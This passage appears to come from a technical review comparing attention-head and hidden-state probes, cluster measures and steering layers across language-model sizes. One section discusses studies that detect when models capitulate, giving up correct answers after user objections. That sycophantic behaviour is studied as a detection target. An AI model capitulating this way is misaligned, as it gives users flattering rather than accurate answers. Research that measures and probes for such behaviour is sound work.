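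Robbani's main measure uses raw distances, so it can't distinguish these two cases. The random projections don't show which case holds either, because a random projection mixes all directions evenly and therefore roughly preserves the distances in the full hidden state. They don't test whether 128 well-chosen dimensions would do as well as the head.

Robbani also trained linear probes to predict how each group answers. A probe on all of layer 11 barely recovered the order of the groups on individual questions, with correlations of 0.02 to 0.07 against a possible maximum above 0.8. The probe on head 16 did no better, at −0.05 to 0.07, even though the head did better than the full layer on the distance measure. Scores this close to zero can't show much about which location is better.

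If dilution does hurt probes, it might hurt them more in larger models. Each layer's heads together write one number for every dimension of the hidden state, which adds up to 16 per dimension by the last layer of Llama 3.2 1B and 80 by the last layer of Llama 3.1 70B. In larger models, this would tend to make probes on the hidden state worse relative to probes on the best head, which is the opposite of what the size hypothesis predicts. Robbani's study does not test this because its models all have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

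The model also may not use the head that represents the groups best. In three of the six types, Robbani copied the output of head 16 from a prompt about one group into a prompt about another. The answers never shifted reliably towards the first group's survey answers, and for race and religion they shifted slightly away from them. Copying all 32 heads of layer 11 had a clear effect only for race and ideology, one of the types with the lowest correlations. There was little behaviour to explain, because even replacing the entire group description in the prompt changed the model's predictions by less than 2% of their average error.

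### Every head in eight models

Aamir and Bin Adil tested whether a model's activations show that it is about to capitulate, meaning give up a correct answer after the user objects. They used five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion. Each model answered up to 568 trivia questions and then received four types of objection: plain doubt, an appeal to an expert, an expression of distress, and an appeal to what other people think. They worded each type in five ways so that the results were less likely to depend on one particular sentence.

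They recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model's second reply. They tested a difference-of-means direction, computed within each question that produced both a capitulation and a firm answer. Comparing within a question keeps the direction from merely separating hard questions from easy ones. They scored the direction on each question after fitting it on all the others. For the heads, they also ran 200 permutations to find the 95th percentile of the maximum over all positions.

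| Model | Hidden-state AUROC | Best-head AUROC | Threshold for best head | Heads above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.678 | 0.742 | 0.742 | 0 of 336 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.632 | 0.677 | 0.678 | 0 of 336 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.617 | 0.706 | 0.700 | 3 of 576 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.778 | 0.840 | 0.821 | 12 of 784 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.720 | 0.800 | 0.781 | 4 of 1,920 |
| Llama 1B | 0.569 | 0.645 | 0.649 | 0 of 512 |
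| Llama 3B | 0.655 | 0.650 | 0.655 | 0 of 672 |
| Llama 8B | 0.710 | 0.716 | 0.701 | 6 of 1,024 |

Head probes and hidden-state probes do well in the same models. Aamir and Bin Adil set an AUROC of 0.70 in advance as the minimum for a usable direction. The hidden state reaches this threshold only in the three models with at least 7 billion parameters, which also have the most heads above it. Both measures peak at Qwen 7B and fall at 14B. Qwen 3B is the only smaller model with any heads above the threshold. It has three, in layers 2, 29 and 35 of 36, and the best exceeds the threshold by only 0.006. Aamir and Bin Adil regard these three heads as noise.

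The best head has a higher AUROC than the hidden state in seven of the eight models. (Aamir and Bin Adil write that this holds in all eight, but their figures for Llama 3B show the reverse.) They attribute the lead to selecting the best of hundreds of heads. The hidden-state figures are also maxima, over a few dozen layers, and the threshold for them did not account for selecting the best layer. The two columns are therefore not a fair comparison of heads and hidden states, though they do show that neither becomes readable at a much smaller model size than the other.

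The thresholds also show why a permutation test is safer than a formula. Qwen 14B has more than twice as many heads as Qwen 7B but a lower threshold, so the highest score expected by chance depends on more than the number of heads. Aamir and Bin Adil originally also required each head to score more than two standard deviations above the mean of its own shuffled scores. For the best head in Qwen 7B, this second threshold was 0.924, far above the 0.821 threshold based on the maximum over all heads. Under the original rule, only Qwen 3B passed and all three larger models failed. They attribute the failures to heavy-tailed shuffled scores, which make the standard deviation misleading, and recommend dropping the second threshold.

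The head counts may also overstate how many heads predict capitulation. Heads in the first layer (layer 0 in the study) have mixed information between token embeddings only once, which is too little to predict whether the model will capitulate. Yet 57% of these heads in Qwen 7B exceeded their individual thresholds, compared with 25% in the middle third of the model. The likely cause is the wording of the objections. Each question appears only once with each type of objection, so a capitulation and a firm answer to the same question always follow different types. If one type causes more capitulation, a head can score well just by detecting that type.

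To check whether the main direction detects only wording, Aamir and Bin Adil computed a separate direction within each type of objection. These directions all agreed at least partly with one another and with the main one, so the main direction probably doesn't detect wording alone. But some of the twelve heads in Qwen 7B may well detect only wording.

The amount of data also limits the comparison across model sizes. Only 61 to 84 questions per model produced both outcomes, except in Qwen 0.5B, where 17 did. Qwen 14B capitulated less often than any other model, so its lower scores may reflect fewer examples instead of a weaker representation. A language model graded the replies. It agreed with one of the researchers on 81% of a sample of 200, all from the two models with about 1 billion parameters. Labeling errors would tend to lower AUROC for both heads and hidden states.

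Aamir and Bin Adil tested causal effect only for the hidden-state direction, by removing it at every layer. In Qwen 7B, the rate of capitulation fell by 4.8 points, from 17.8% to 13.0% (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 8.3 points). In Llama 8B, whose direction barely passed the usability test, the rate rose by 1.4 points, which is consistent with no effect. In Qwen 1.5B it fell by 2.1 points, which is also not significant. They did not run the test on Qwen 14B. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the strength of a direction predicts whether the model uses it. Three models are few for such a claim, and the interval for Qwen 1.5B includes an effect as large as the one in Qwen 7B.

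Aamir and Bin Adil tested Llama 3.2 3B, as did Genadi and colleagues, but their results were almost opposite. Genadi and colleagues found a subset of heads with high accuracy, while Aamir and Bin Adil found none that beat chance. The studies share one objection almost word for word, but it is only one of the twenty that Aamir and Bin Adil used. The questions and almost everything about the measurement also differ. Genadi and colleagues used trained probes, which can outperform a difference of means, and did not compare outcomes within the same question. Their dialogues also include the second reply. The heads they found may therefore reflect capitulation as it happens, or the difficulty of the question, whereas Aamir and Bin Adil tried to predict capitulation in advance. Aamir and Bin Adil say their data cannot show which difference matters.

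### Maps of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B

Neither study includes a model above 14 billion parameters. An older study, *From Imitation to Introspection* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024), trained a probe on every attention head in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral-Nemo (12 billion parameters) and InternLM2.5 (20 billion). It covers ten concepts that the researchers associate with self-consciousness, including belief, intention and deception. In practice, each probe had to separate correct from incorrect answers to questions about the concept. The researchers trained the probes on four fifths of the data and tested them on the rest.

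They plotted the average accuracy of the heads in each layer against relative depth. The curves for a given concept look similar in all four models. For belief, accuracy rises in the middle layers and is low at both ends, while for sequential planning it is almost flat. The curves don't suggest that probes for these concepts work best at very different relative depths in the 8B and 70B models.

Averaging probe accuracy over all heads in a layer avoids selection bias, but it can hide whether the signal is concentrated in a few heads. If a probe on one of the 64 heads in a layer of Llama 3.1 70B is 95% accurate and probes on the others are at chance, the average is 50.7%, the same as if every probe were 50.7% accurate. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads per layer, so one such head would give an average of 51.4%. The average can therefore fall with model size even if the best head stays equally good.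 The spread between heads would show whether accuracy is concentrated. In the 70B example, the standard deviation is 5.6 points with one strong head and zero with equal heads. Chen and colleagues plotted this spread as a shaded band, but they did not use it to compare concentration between models, and they did not probe the hidden state.

### Do heads fall behind as models grow?

The best head's lead over hidden states shows no decline as the Qwen2.5 models get larger. From the smallest of the five models to the largest, the lead in AUROC is 0.064, 0.045, 0.089, 0.062 and 0.080. However, selection bias and the width handicap could both inflate the lead in the larger models, which could hide a modest decline.

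The Llama results appear to fit the hypothesis better, but they are weak evidence for it. The lead falls from 0.076 at 1B to −0.005 at 3B and 0.006 at 8B. The lead at 1B is probably an artefact of selecting the best head, because the best heads in the two smaller models did no better than luck would explain. Meta also derived the 1B and 3B models from the 8B model, whereas Alibaba trained each Qwen2.5 model separately.

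Probes can read capitulation from more heads in Qwen 7B than in the smaller Qwen models, which is consistent with the concept becoming more diffuse, in the sense that many heads carry it. But the probe on the best head also improves, and it should get worse if the concept were spread more thinly across heads. A simpler description is that capitulation became easier to read from both attention heads and hidden states at about the same model size.

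Image models are a looser comparison. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) used 18 datasets to measure how much a probe gains from the best choice of layer and component in four families of image models. The gain did not differ significantly between sizes in any family. However, each family had only three or four sizes, so the test could easily have missed a moderate trend. The best component could also change from one size to the next while the gain stayed the same.

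The evidence on reading therefore gives little support to the idea that hidden states overtake heads as language models grow, but it isn't strong enough to rule that idea out. A fairer test would choose both the head and the layer on one set of texts, score them on another, and repeat this at each size of a separately trained family. It would also need enough training texts to fit a probe to the widest hidden state. Otherwise, heads could score better in the largest models only because they have fewer dimensions to fit.

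## Are concept clusters blurrier in larger models?

Few studies have compared concept clusters across model sizes, and their results don't show a consistent trend. Part of the problem is that the usual clustering scores fall as activations get wider, even if the concept stays just as easy to read. If concepts do become more diffuse as models grow, we might expect a plot of activations to show favourable and unfavourable reviews as two separate clouds in a small model and one mixed cloud in a large one.

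### Four measures of cluster structure

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. Researchers usually plot the first two or three and colour each text's point by its label. This plot leaves out every other direction, so a concept that accounts for little of the variation may not show up.

K-means sorts activations into k groups without using labels. It starts with k centres, assigns each activation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. To measure accuracy, researchers match the groups to labels on one set of texts and test that matching on another.

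The silhouette score compares distances within and between groups. For text i, let aᵢ be its average distance to the other texts in its own group, and bᵢ its average distance to the texts in the nearest other group. Then

sᵢ = (bᵢ − aᵢ) / max(aᵢ, bᵢ)

A text with a = 2 and b = 5 scores 0.6. A score near 0 means the text is about as close to the other group as to its own, and a negative score means it is closer to the other group. *LASA* (2026) averages the score over all texts at each layer of a language model, once with the texts grouped by language and once by meaning. Even clear clusters usually score well below 1. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), the hidden states for correct facts were clearly separate from those for one type of made-up answer, with silhouettes of 0.33 to 0.40. For another type, the silhouettes were within 0.003 of zero.

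Representational similarity analysis (RSA) does not require sorting the items into groups. The researcher computes the distance between every pair of items, repeats this at a second location or with a different prompt, and correlates the two lists of distances. Robbani's comparison of activations with survey answers was a version of RSA. The number of distances depends only on the number of items, so RSA can compare activations of different widths.

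A probe can succeed where all four measures show little structure. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023) notes that a linear classifier with few errors does not imply well-defined clusters in recurrent networks, an older type of language model.

### Why wider activations look blurrier

Suppose that positive and negative reviews both have independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension, and that their centroids (the group averages) are 4 apart. In a model of width p, a typical review lies about √p from its own centroid because the squared deviations add up, so the distance between the centroids is 4/√p times this spread. The best linear probe uses only the position along the line through the centroids, where the groups are 4 standard deviations apart (d′ = 4), so its accuracy is Φ(2) = 97.7% at any width.

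| Width | Centroid distance / spread | Silhouette | Best linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.35 | 0.030 | 97.7% |
| 4,096 | 0.063 | 0.0010 | 97.7% |
| 8,192 | 0.044 | 0.0005 | 97.7% |

These are the widths of one attention head in Llama 3.1 8B or 70B, the 8B model's hidden state, and the 70B model's hidden state. In 8,192 dimensions, two reviews from the same group are typically 128.00 apart and two from different groups 128.06, so the silhouette is almost zero. If we measured distance only along the line through the centroids, the silhouette would be about 0.69 at every width. *Human-interpretable clustering of short-text using large language models* (2024) found the same effect in synthetic data, where even the true groups had lower silhouettes as noise increased.

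PCA also gets worse as the number of dimensions grows. In the example, the variance is 5 along the line through the centroids and 1 in every other direction, so PCA would find the concept with enough texts. By a standard result in random matrix theory, the first component carries information about the concept only if the extra variance, here 4, exceeds √(p/N), where p is the number of dimensions and N is the number of texts. With 200 texts, this threshold is 0.8 in 128 dimensions, 4.5 in 4,096 and 6.4 in 8,192. The plot would therefore show two clouds for the head and one for either hidden state.

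Real activations do not vary equally in all directions, so the important quantity is the effective dimension. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, define it as

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where the λ are the variances along the principal components. It equals p if all p variances are the same, and 1 if a single direction has all the variance. If only 100 of the 8,192 dimensions had any noise, the centroid distance in the example would be 0.40 times the spread, and the plot would look at least as clear as for a single head. A larger model's clusters should therefore look blurrier only if its effective dimension also grows.

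### Fairer comparisons

Whitening rescales the activations so that the noise within each group has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. This stops a few noisy directions, such as one that tracks text length, from dominating the distances. Whitening doesn't change the example, where the noise is already uniform. After whitening, the distance between the centroids equals d′, so a researcher can report it directly instead of dividing by the spread.

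Whitening needs a lot of data, since the covariance matrix of an 8,192-dimensional hidden state has 33.6 million distinct entries. Errors in the centroids also inflate the distance between them. With 1,000 texts, the example's true distance of 4 would be measured as about 4.1 in 128 dimensions and 7.0 in 8,192, which makes the wider model look better. A researcher can remove this bias by computing the difference between the centroids separately on each half of the texts and taking the dot product of the two differences. On average, this gives the true squared distance.

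Another approach is to project all activations to the same width, but a random projection doesn't make the clusters clearer. Projecting the example from 4,096 dimensions to 128 shrinks the centroid distance from 4 to about 0.7 and leaves the noise in each remaining dimension unchanged. The ratio of distance to spread stays at 0.063, while the accuracy of the best probe drops to 64%. Random projections are mainly useful as a control for width, as in Robbani's study. A learned projection can preserve the concept. *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?* (2025) reduced activations to 36 dimensions with either PCA or a method that finds the directions that best separate the labels. It fitted both on one set of speakers and computed silhouettes on another.

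Researchers can also compare cluster scores with those from shuffled labels, as they do for probes. In the example, a silhouette of 0.0005 from 1,000 texts would be far above any score from shuffled labels. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) used a similar test on 40 combinations of model and dataset. In every one, the k-means groups had a higher silhouette than all 200 random groupings with the same group sizes. However, k-means forms compact groups, so it would probably score higher than random groupings even on pure noise. A stricter test would rerun k-means on data with the structure removed. A score above chance also shows only that a cluster exists, not that it is clearer in one model than in another.

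In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) measured how well two groups of texts separate in the final-layer hidden states of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters. They divided the distance between the groups by the distance within them, so a ratio of 1 means no separation. For sentences about computer science and sentences about Shakespeare, the ratio was 1.41 in GPT-OSS-20B and 1.49 in BERT-large. For hateful tweets and other tweets, it was 1.01 in both models, and they conclude that the models' representations of these two groups are completely entangled.

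The ratio does not show that concept clusters are blurrier in larger models. If BERT-large had equal noise in all 1,024 dimensions, a ratio of 1.012 would correspond to a d′ of about 5, and a probe could be 99% accurate. If the noise were in only 50 dimensions, d′ would be 1.1 and a probe could be at most 71% accurate. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of size, because the two models differ in architecture and training.

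Researchers can also avoid the width problem by comparing something that has the same dimensions in every model, such as the table of attention weights that each head produces for a 256-token text. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to fill in missing parts of these tables for StarCoder2 3B, a code model. On tables from the 7B version, its error was 9% higher than that of a network trained on the 7B version itself. On the 15B version, the gap was 26%. The attention patterns are therefore fairly similar across sizes, but they show only where a head attends, not what information it retrieves.

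### Clear clusters in one or two heads

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found clusters that a few attention heads produce and the hidden state then carries. They gave a model ten labelled words and added a concept vector to the hidden state at one of them. The model had to name the altered position or answer "none". The doses were very large, at 300% to 600%, and for each model they kept only the 300 concepts whose edits it located best. The clusters correspond to the position of the edit, which is a more artificial concept than sentiment or sycophancy.

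At each layer, k-means clustered the hidden states at the last token of the prompt. Its accuracy rose sharply between two adjacent layers in all three models. In PCA plots, the ten positions mostly overlapped at the first of these layers and formed ten separate clusters at the second.

Zou and colleagues then replaced the output of one head at a time with its output from an unedited run. For most heads this made almost no difference, but for one or two heads in the layer where the clusters appeared, it clearly reduced the number of correct answers. They call these router heads. In PCA plots, the outputs of the router heads form a separate cluster for each position, while the outputs of every other head in the layer form a single mixed cloud. The researchers chose the router heads by causal effect, not by how clear their clusters were, so selection bias does not explain why these heads also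 have separate clusters.

| Model | Layer where clusters appear (from 0) | Router heads in that layer | Correct positions | Answers that follow redirected attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 24 of 36 | 2 of 32 | 54% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 of 32 | 1 of 32 | 44% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29 of 48 | 2 of 16 | 66% | 36% |

The plots probably exaggerate the contrast between heads. Each point is an average over thirty sets of words, which removes much of the noise, and the plots of head outputs include only points where the model mostly answered correctly. They also show just three directions per head, so a probe might still read the position from heads that look mixed.

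The last column comes from a test in which Zou and colleagues forced the router heads to attend to a different position. Gemma, the largest model, followed the redirected attention least often, but it may rely on its router heads about as much as the other two models do. When Zou and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from a run with the edit at another position, 38% to 40% of answers named that position in all three models. Each model comes from a different family, so any difference could be due to architecture or training instead of size.

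A second group, the gate heads, affects whether the model reports a position. Restoring the outputs of 32 gate heads to their values from an unedited run raised the share of "none" answers from 38% to 82% in Qwen, from 25% to 61% in Llama, and from 24% to 81% in Gemma. Zou and colleagues used the same number of gate heads in every model, so these results don't show whether larger models need more of them.

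### Fewer clusters in larger Pythia models

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) compares Pythia models of different sizes and appears to support the idea that clusters get blurrier in larger models. It groups tokens by their susceptibilities, which measure how parts of a model respond to small changes in the data. It found 510 clusters in Pythia 14M and between 241 and 358 in larger models.

However, tokens from the same cluster in Pythia 14M were still close together in every larger model tested, up to 1.4 billion parameters, while random sets of tokens were not. The paper suggests that distances may be noisier in higher dimensions, as in the worked example, that larger models may respond to more patterns in the data, and that their susceptibilities are harder to estimate. The decline in the number of clusters therefore doesn't show that individual concepts became weaker. The result also may not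 carry over to heads or hidden states, because it is based on susceptibilities rather than activations.

### A shared subspace from 3B to 70B

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the opposite trend in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*. After seeing up to 48 examples, their models had to name an object from a description, such as "ukulele" for "a small guitar having four strings". The dataset contains 1,854 objects. For each model, the researchers looked for a subspace (a limited set of directions in the hidden state) in which the objects keep the same arrangement from the middle layers to the late ones. They kept only directions whose match across layers was better than when the objects were shuffled.

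| Model | Hidden-state width | Subspace dimensions | Share of width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,048 | 1,537 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3,584 | 1,292 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,120 | 1,221 | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 1,250 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 1,180 | 14% |

The subspace has fewer dimensions in larger models, even though Llama 3.1 70B needed more principal components than the smaller models to capture 95% of the variance in a layer. Xu and colleagues also used RSA to compare the arrangement of the objects after different sets of examples, and found that it was more stable in the larger models. The subspaces have similar widths, so the width problem should affect this result much less than it would affect a comparison of full hidden states. Xu and colleagues conclude that larger models represent the relations between concepts in a more coherent and compressed form.

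The dimension counts are weaker evidence than the RSA result. With 1,854 objects, no subspace can have more than 1,853 dimensions, so its share of the model's width tends to fall as models get wider. The search for shared directions also covered 42 layers in Llama 3.1 70B but only five in Qwen2.5 3B. A direction therefore has to persist across more layers to count in the larger model, which alone could reduce the number found.

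To test whether the subspace affects performance, Xu and colleagues scrambled part of the prompt and restored only the subspace component of the hidden state from the original run. In Llama 3.1 70B, this recovered up to 91% of the lost performance when the example descriptions were wrong, and up to 98% when the final description was wrong. In smaller models, the subspace had less of an advantage over a random subspace of the same dimension, and in Qwen2.5 3B the random subspace often did as well or better. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that smaller models rely on more diffuse representations.

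But the random subspace is a much harder baseline to beat in a small model. On average, a random subspace that spans a given share of the model's width contains that same share of any vector's squared length, so restoring one restores about 14% of the difference between the two runs in Llama 3.1 70B and 75% in Qwen2.5 3B. This explains much of the narrower gap, but not why random subspaces sometimes did better. A fairer baseline would cover the same share of the hidden state in every model.

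The results for individual heads are mixed. In Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 32B, many of the same heads were causal whichever part of the prompt was wrong, and these heads wrote strongly into the subspace. In the smaller models, the causal heads were more diffuse, and some wrote into the subspace less strongly than other heads. This is the opposite of what the size hypothesis predicts. But each head tended to contribute a smaller share of the subspace's total activity in the larger models, which Xu and colleagues interpret as computation spread over more heads.

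Some of that decline occurs because the larger model has more heads. Llama 3.1 70B has five times as many as the 8B model, so the average head's share would be about five times smaller even if the heads were just as specialised. The share supplied by the top 1% of heads would measure concentration better. Counting function-vector heads, which carry the task from a prompt's examples, is also a more direct test.

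### Separable clusters that the model does not use

Yang and colleagues compared how well seven models separate the labels in six classification datasets, including film reviews. The models were Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B, Llama 3 8B and 70B, and Gemma 2B and 7B. They measured separability as the held-out accuracy of a linear probe on the hidden state. They also measured alignment, or how closely the direction that separates the labels matches the direction that makes the model output one label word instead of the other.

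With eight examples in the prompt, separability in all seven models rose in the early layers and then levelled off, after which alignment rose sharply. Yang and colleagues report no trend with size in either measure. Their data are not ideal for finding one, because they ran every model above 10 billion parameters at reduced numerical precision and trained each probe on at most 500 texts. Using so few texts puts wide hidden states at a disadvantage.

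In Llama 2 70B, removing the examples from the prompt lowered accuracy by about 80 percentage points but hardly changed separability. The hidden state still distinguished the labels, but not along a direction that led to the right output. Yang and colleagues prove that a model's accuracy cannot exceed the best possible separability. Accuracy reaches this limit when the direction that separates the labels matches the one that determines the output, and no other word scores higher than the labels.

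Different attention heads contribute to the two properties. Yang and colleagues ablated the 10% of heads that attend most strongly to the previous token, which made the clusters less separable and lowered accuracy from 81% to 33%. Ablating the 10% that copy most strongly from earlier examples left separability largely intact but lowered accuracy to 2.5%. Ablating random heads had little effect.

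## Which layer is best for reading, and is it best for steering?

Most concepts are about equally easy to read from any hidden state in the middle of a model or later, so the highest-scoring layer is often only slightly better than the others in that range. The choice of layer matters much more for steering, and the best layer depends on the concept and on how researchers measure the change in behaviour. There is no good evidence that the relative depth of the best layer for reading or for steering shifts steadily with model size, but few studies have checked.

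### How flat the reading curves are

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared hidden states at ten depths in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They used probes to distinguish true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions, and positive from negative Yelp reviews. They also probed for a third concept, "unknown", which was whether the model would fail to answer a trivia question correctly in six attempts.

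The scores rise steeply at first, then level off. For truthfulness in Gemma, AUROC goes from 0.821 at an eighth of the depth to 0.947 at three eighths. Sadeghi and Becker write that each curve varies by at most 0.04 from that depth upward, and their figures show a range of less than 0.03 in every case.

| Concept | Model | Best depth | Depths within 0.01 of the best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.44 | 0.38–0.56 |
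| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.50 | 0.44–0.63 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.50 | 0.44–0.56 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.44 | 0.31–0.63 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.56 | 0.38–0.75 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.44 | 0.38–0.75 |
| Unknown | Llama | 0.88 | 0.38–0.88 |
| Unknown | Qwen | 0.56 | 0.38–0.88 |
| Unknown | Gemma | 0.50 | 0.38–0.63 |

Someone who looked only at the best depths would conclude that Llama represents "unknown" twice as deep in the network as truthfulness. But the AUROC for "unknown" is 0.921 at the best layer and 0.915 at a depth of 0.44, so the difference in depth means very little. All nine ranges in the last column include the depths from 0.44 to 0.56. (The sweep stopped at 0.88, so some ranges may extend further.)

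Differences this small are hard to measure. For sentiment in Llama, the 95% confidence interval at the best layer runs from 0.971 to 0.989, which implies a standard error of about 0.0046. If two layers have true AUROCs that differ by 0.002, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8 because both probes score the same reviews, the standard error of the difference is about 0.0029. The worse layer would then score higher about a quarter of the time. When Sadeghi and Becker chose the layer on one half of the held-out texts and scored it on the other, the best layer for sentiment in Llama changed from 14 to 16, with a margin of 0.002.

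The choice of tokens mattered more than the choice of layer. The main probe reads the last token of the text. Using the same direction but taking the highest score over all tokens lowered AUROC by 0.04 to 0.10 for truthfulness and sentiment. Reading different tokens could therefore make two studies' results differ by more than the gap between the best and worst layers in the second half of a model.

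The best layer for truthfulness is layer 14 of 32 in Llama and layer 24 of 48 in Gemma. The layer numbers differ by ten, but the relative depths, 0.44 and 0.50, are adjacent in the list of depths that Sadeghi and Becker tested.

### Curves with several peaks

A reading curve can also have more than one peak. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, tracked seven concepts, including sentiment, negation and credibility, through 35 models from eight families with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each concept had 250 pairs of contrasting texts. Henry's separation score for layer l is

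S(l) = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ / √(½(tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋))

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of the two groups, and tr Σ is the total variance of a group over all dimensions. This is the distance between the group averages divided by the typical spread, the same kind of ratio that makes clusters look blurrier in wider activations.

S may peak at a different layer than probe accuracy does, because S also depends on how many directions the noise occupies. That number can vary between layers even though all hidden states in one model have the same width. If it doubled from one layer to the next, S would drop by 29% even if the best linear probe stayed just as accurate. Henry acknowledges that S does not always follow linear separability and uses it because it needs no training.

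Henry's software finds the peaks of the curve and splits it at the lowest point between neighbouring peaks. Each segment is called a "concept allocation zone". Each concept has an average of 2.20 zones in each model, counting peaks that stand out by as little as 0.5% of the curve's maximum. Every layer belongs to some zone, so a zone is a stretch of the curve rather than a special part of the network.

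The peaks can be far apart. Causation in OPT 2.7B peaks at 3%, 12% and 72% of the depth, and credibility in GPT-2 XL has its main peak at 94% and a smaller one at 19%. If two such peaks have similar heights, a small change in either height can move the "best layer" across half the network, even though neither peak has moved. The separating directions at the two peaks also differ. In 34 cases with a shallow and a deep peak, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept (1 means the same direction).

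When a concept has several peaks, the choice of main peak can determine whether concepts appear to form in a consistent order across models. Henry ranked the seven concepts by depth in each of 29 models and compared each ranking with the average ranking, using a rank correlation τ. When the main peak was defined as the one with the highest combined score for prominence, width and coherence, the median τ was 0.05, so the models had no common order. When it was defined as the tallest peak, the median τ for the same activations was 0.43, which supports a common order.

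The depth at which a concept peaks also depends on the texts used to measure it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all the pairs in the main analysis. Henry tested four models with both these pairs and pairs written by fourteen different models, and the peak depth of a concept changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points. A study of small models and a study of large ones could easily differ by that much just because they used different texts.

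Henry made seven predictions before running the analysis, and none was confirmed. Only one involved model size, and it was about the number of peaks, not their depth. Across 26 models, the correlation between size and how often concepts had several peaks was 0.11, but the 95% confidence interval extends to about 0.47, so a moderate increase with size remains possible. A smaller model can still have more zones per concept than a larger one. Pythia 160M averages 3.1, while GPT-2 XL, which is almost ten times as large, has ten zones for seven concepts.

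### A direction that turns from layer to layer

In a follow-up, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), Henry examined how the difference-of-means direction changes within a zone. Across 29 models and 17 concepts, the cosine similarity between the directions at a zone's first and last layers averaged 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees. Sampling error alone would have lowered the similarity only to about 0.97.

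This affects steering as well as reading. If an experimenter takes a vector from the start of a typical zone and adds it at the end, only about 8% of its squared length lies along the direction that separates the concept there. A fair comparison of layers therefore requires computing a new direction at each one.

Henry proposed taking the direction from the end of the zone, once the direction has stopped turning, and testing it at the next layer. This worked better than the direction from the separation peak in 341 of 493 combinations of concept and model (69%). But the new layer is usually deeper than the peak, and depth alone could give it an advantage. Henry therefore compared it with other layers at similar depths, ablating the same number of layers in both conditions. It then worked better in only 263 of 493 combinations (53%), which is no better than chance. The benefit came from going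 deeper, and there is no evidence that waiting for the direction to settle helped.

The preference for the later layer showed no clear trend with model size. Models below 500 million parameters fell into two groups, only one of which did badly.

The tests also show that the directions causally affect at least later activations. Removing the concept's direction reduced its separation by 66.3% on average, while removing a random direction reduced it by 0.07%. But separation is a property of activations, not of the model's output. Henry reports a small behavioural test in which removing the direction at a separation peak affected next-token predictions no more than removing it at a matched control layer.

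How much the layer matters may also depend on the model family. In Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT, removing the direction worked about equally well at any layer after the concept had formed. In Qwen and Gemma, the choice of layer mattered more. Qwen and Gemma are newer designs, so almost any feature that changed between the two groups could be the reason.

### Steering peaks are sharper

Sadeghi and Becker repeated their depth sweep with steering. At each layer they added the difference of means for truthfulness or sentiment, with a dose of 10% in Llama and Qwen and 1% in Gemma, whose hidden states have much larger norms. For truthfulness, they measured the change in the gap in log-likelihood between the correct answer and the most likely false answer. For sentiment, they gave the model the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and measured the change in the log-odds of a positive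 next word.

| Concept | Model | Best depth for reading | Best depth for steering | Effect at best depth | Effect at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.455 | 0.041 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.600 | 0.096 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.561 | 0.030 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.44 | 0.88 | 1.135 | 0.974 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.56 | 0.88 | 1.359 | 1.266 |
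| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.967 | 0.627 |

At three quarters of the model's depth, a probe reads truthfulness almost as well as at its best layer, losing at most about 0.02 AUROC. But steering at that depth has only 5% to 16% of its maximum effect, which someone choosing a layer by the probe's score could not tell from the score.

Steering sentiment, by contrast, works about equally well from the middle of the network to the end of the sweep in Llama, and in Qwen the effect keeps growing with depth. In all three models, therefore, the best steering layer is slightly earlier than the best reading layer for truthfulness and later for sentiment, so no single correction, such as steering a few layers before the probe's peak, would work for both.

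The comparison between layers has one weakness. Sadeghi and Becker used the same dose at every layer, but a given dose can disturb unrelated text more at one layer than at another. They measured this side effect at each layer but did not hold it constant across layers, so some of the layers with large effects may also disturb unrelated text more.

### Reading a concept through the model's own output

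A steering vector can fail because the rest of the model does not turn it into the desired word. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tests for this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and token-scoring matrix to an earlier layer's hidden state. The paper's diagnostic, linear accessibility, is the share of prompts for which the correct answer then gets the highest score.

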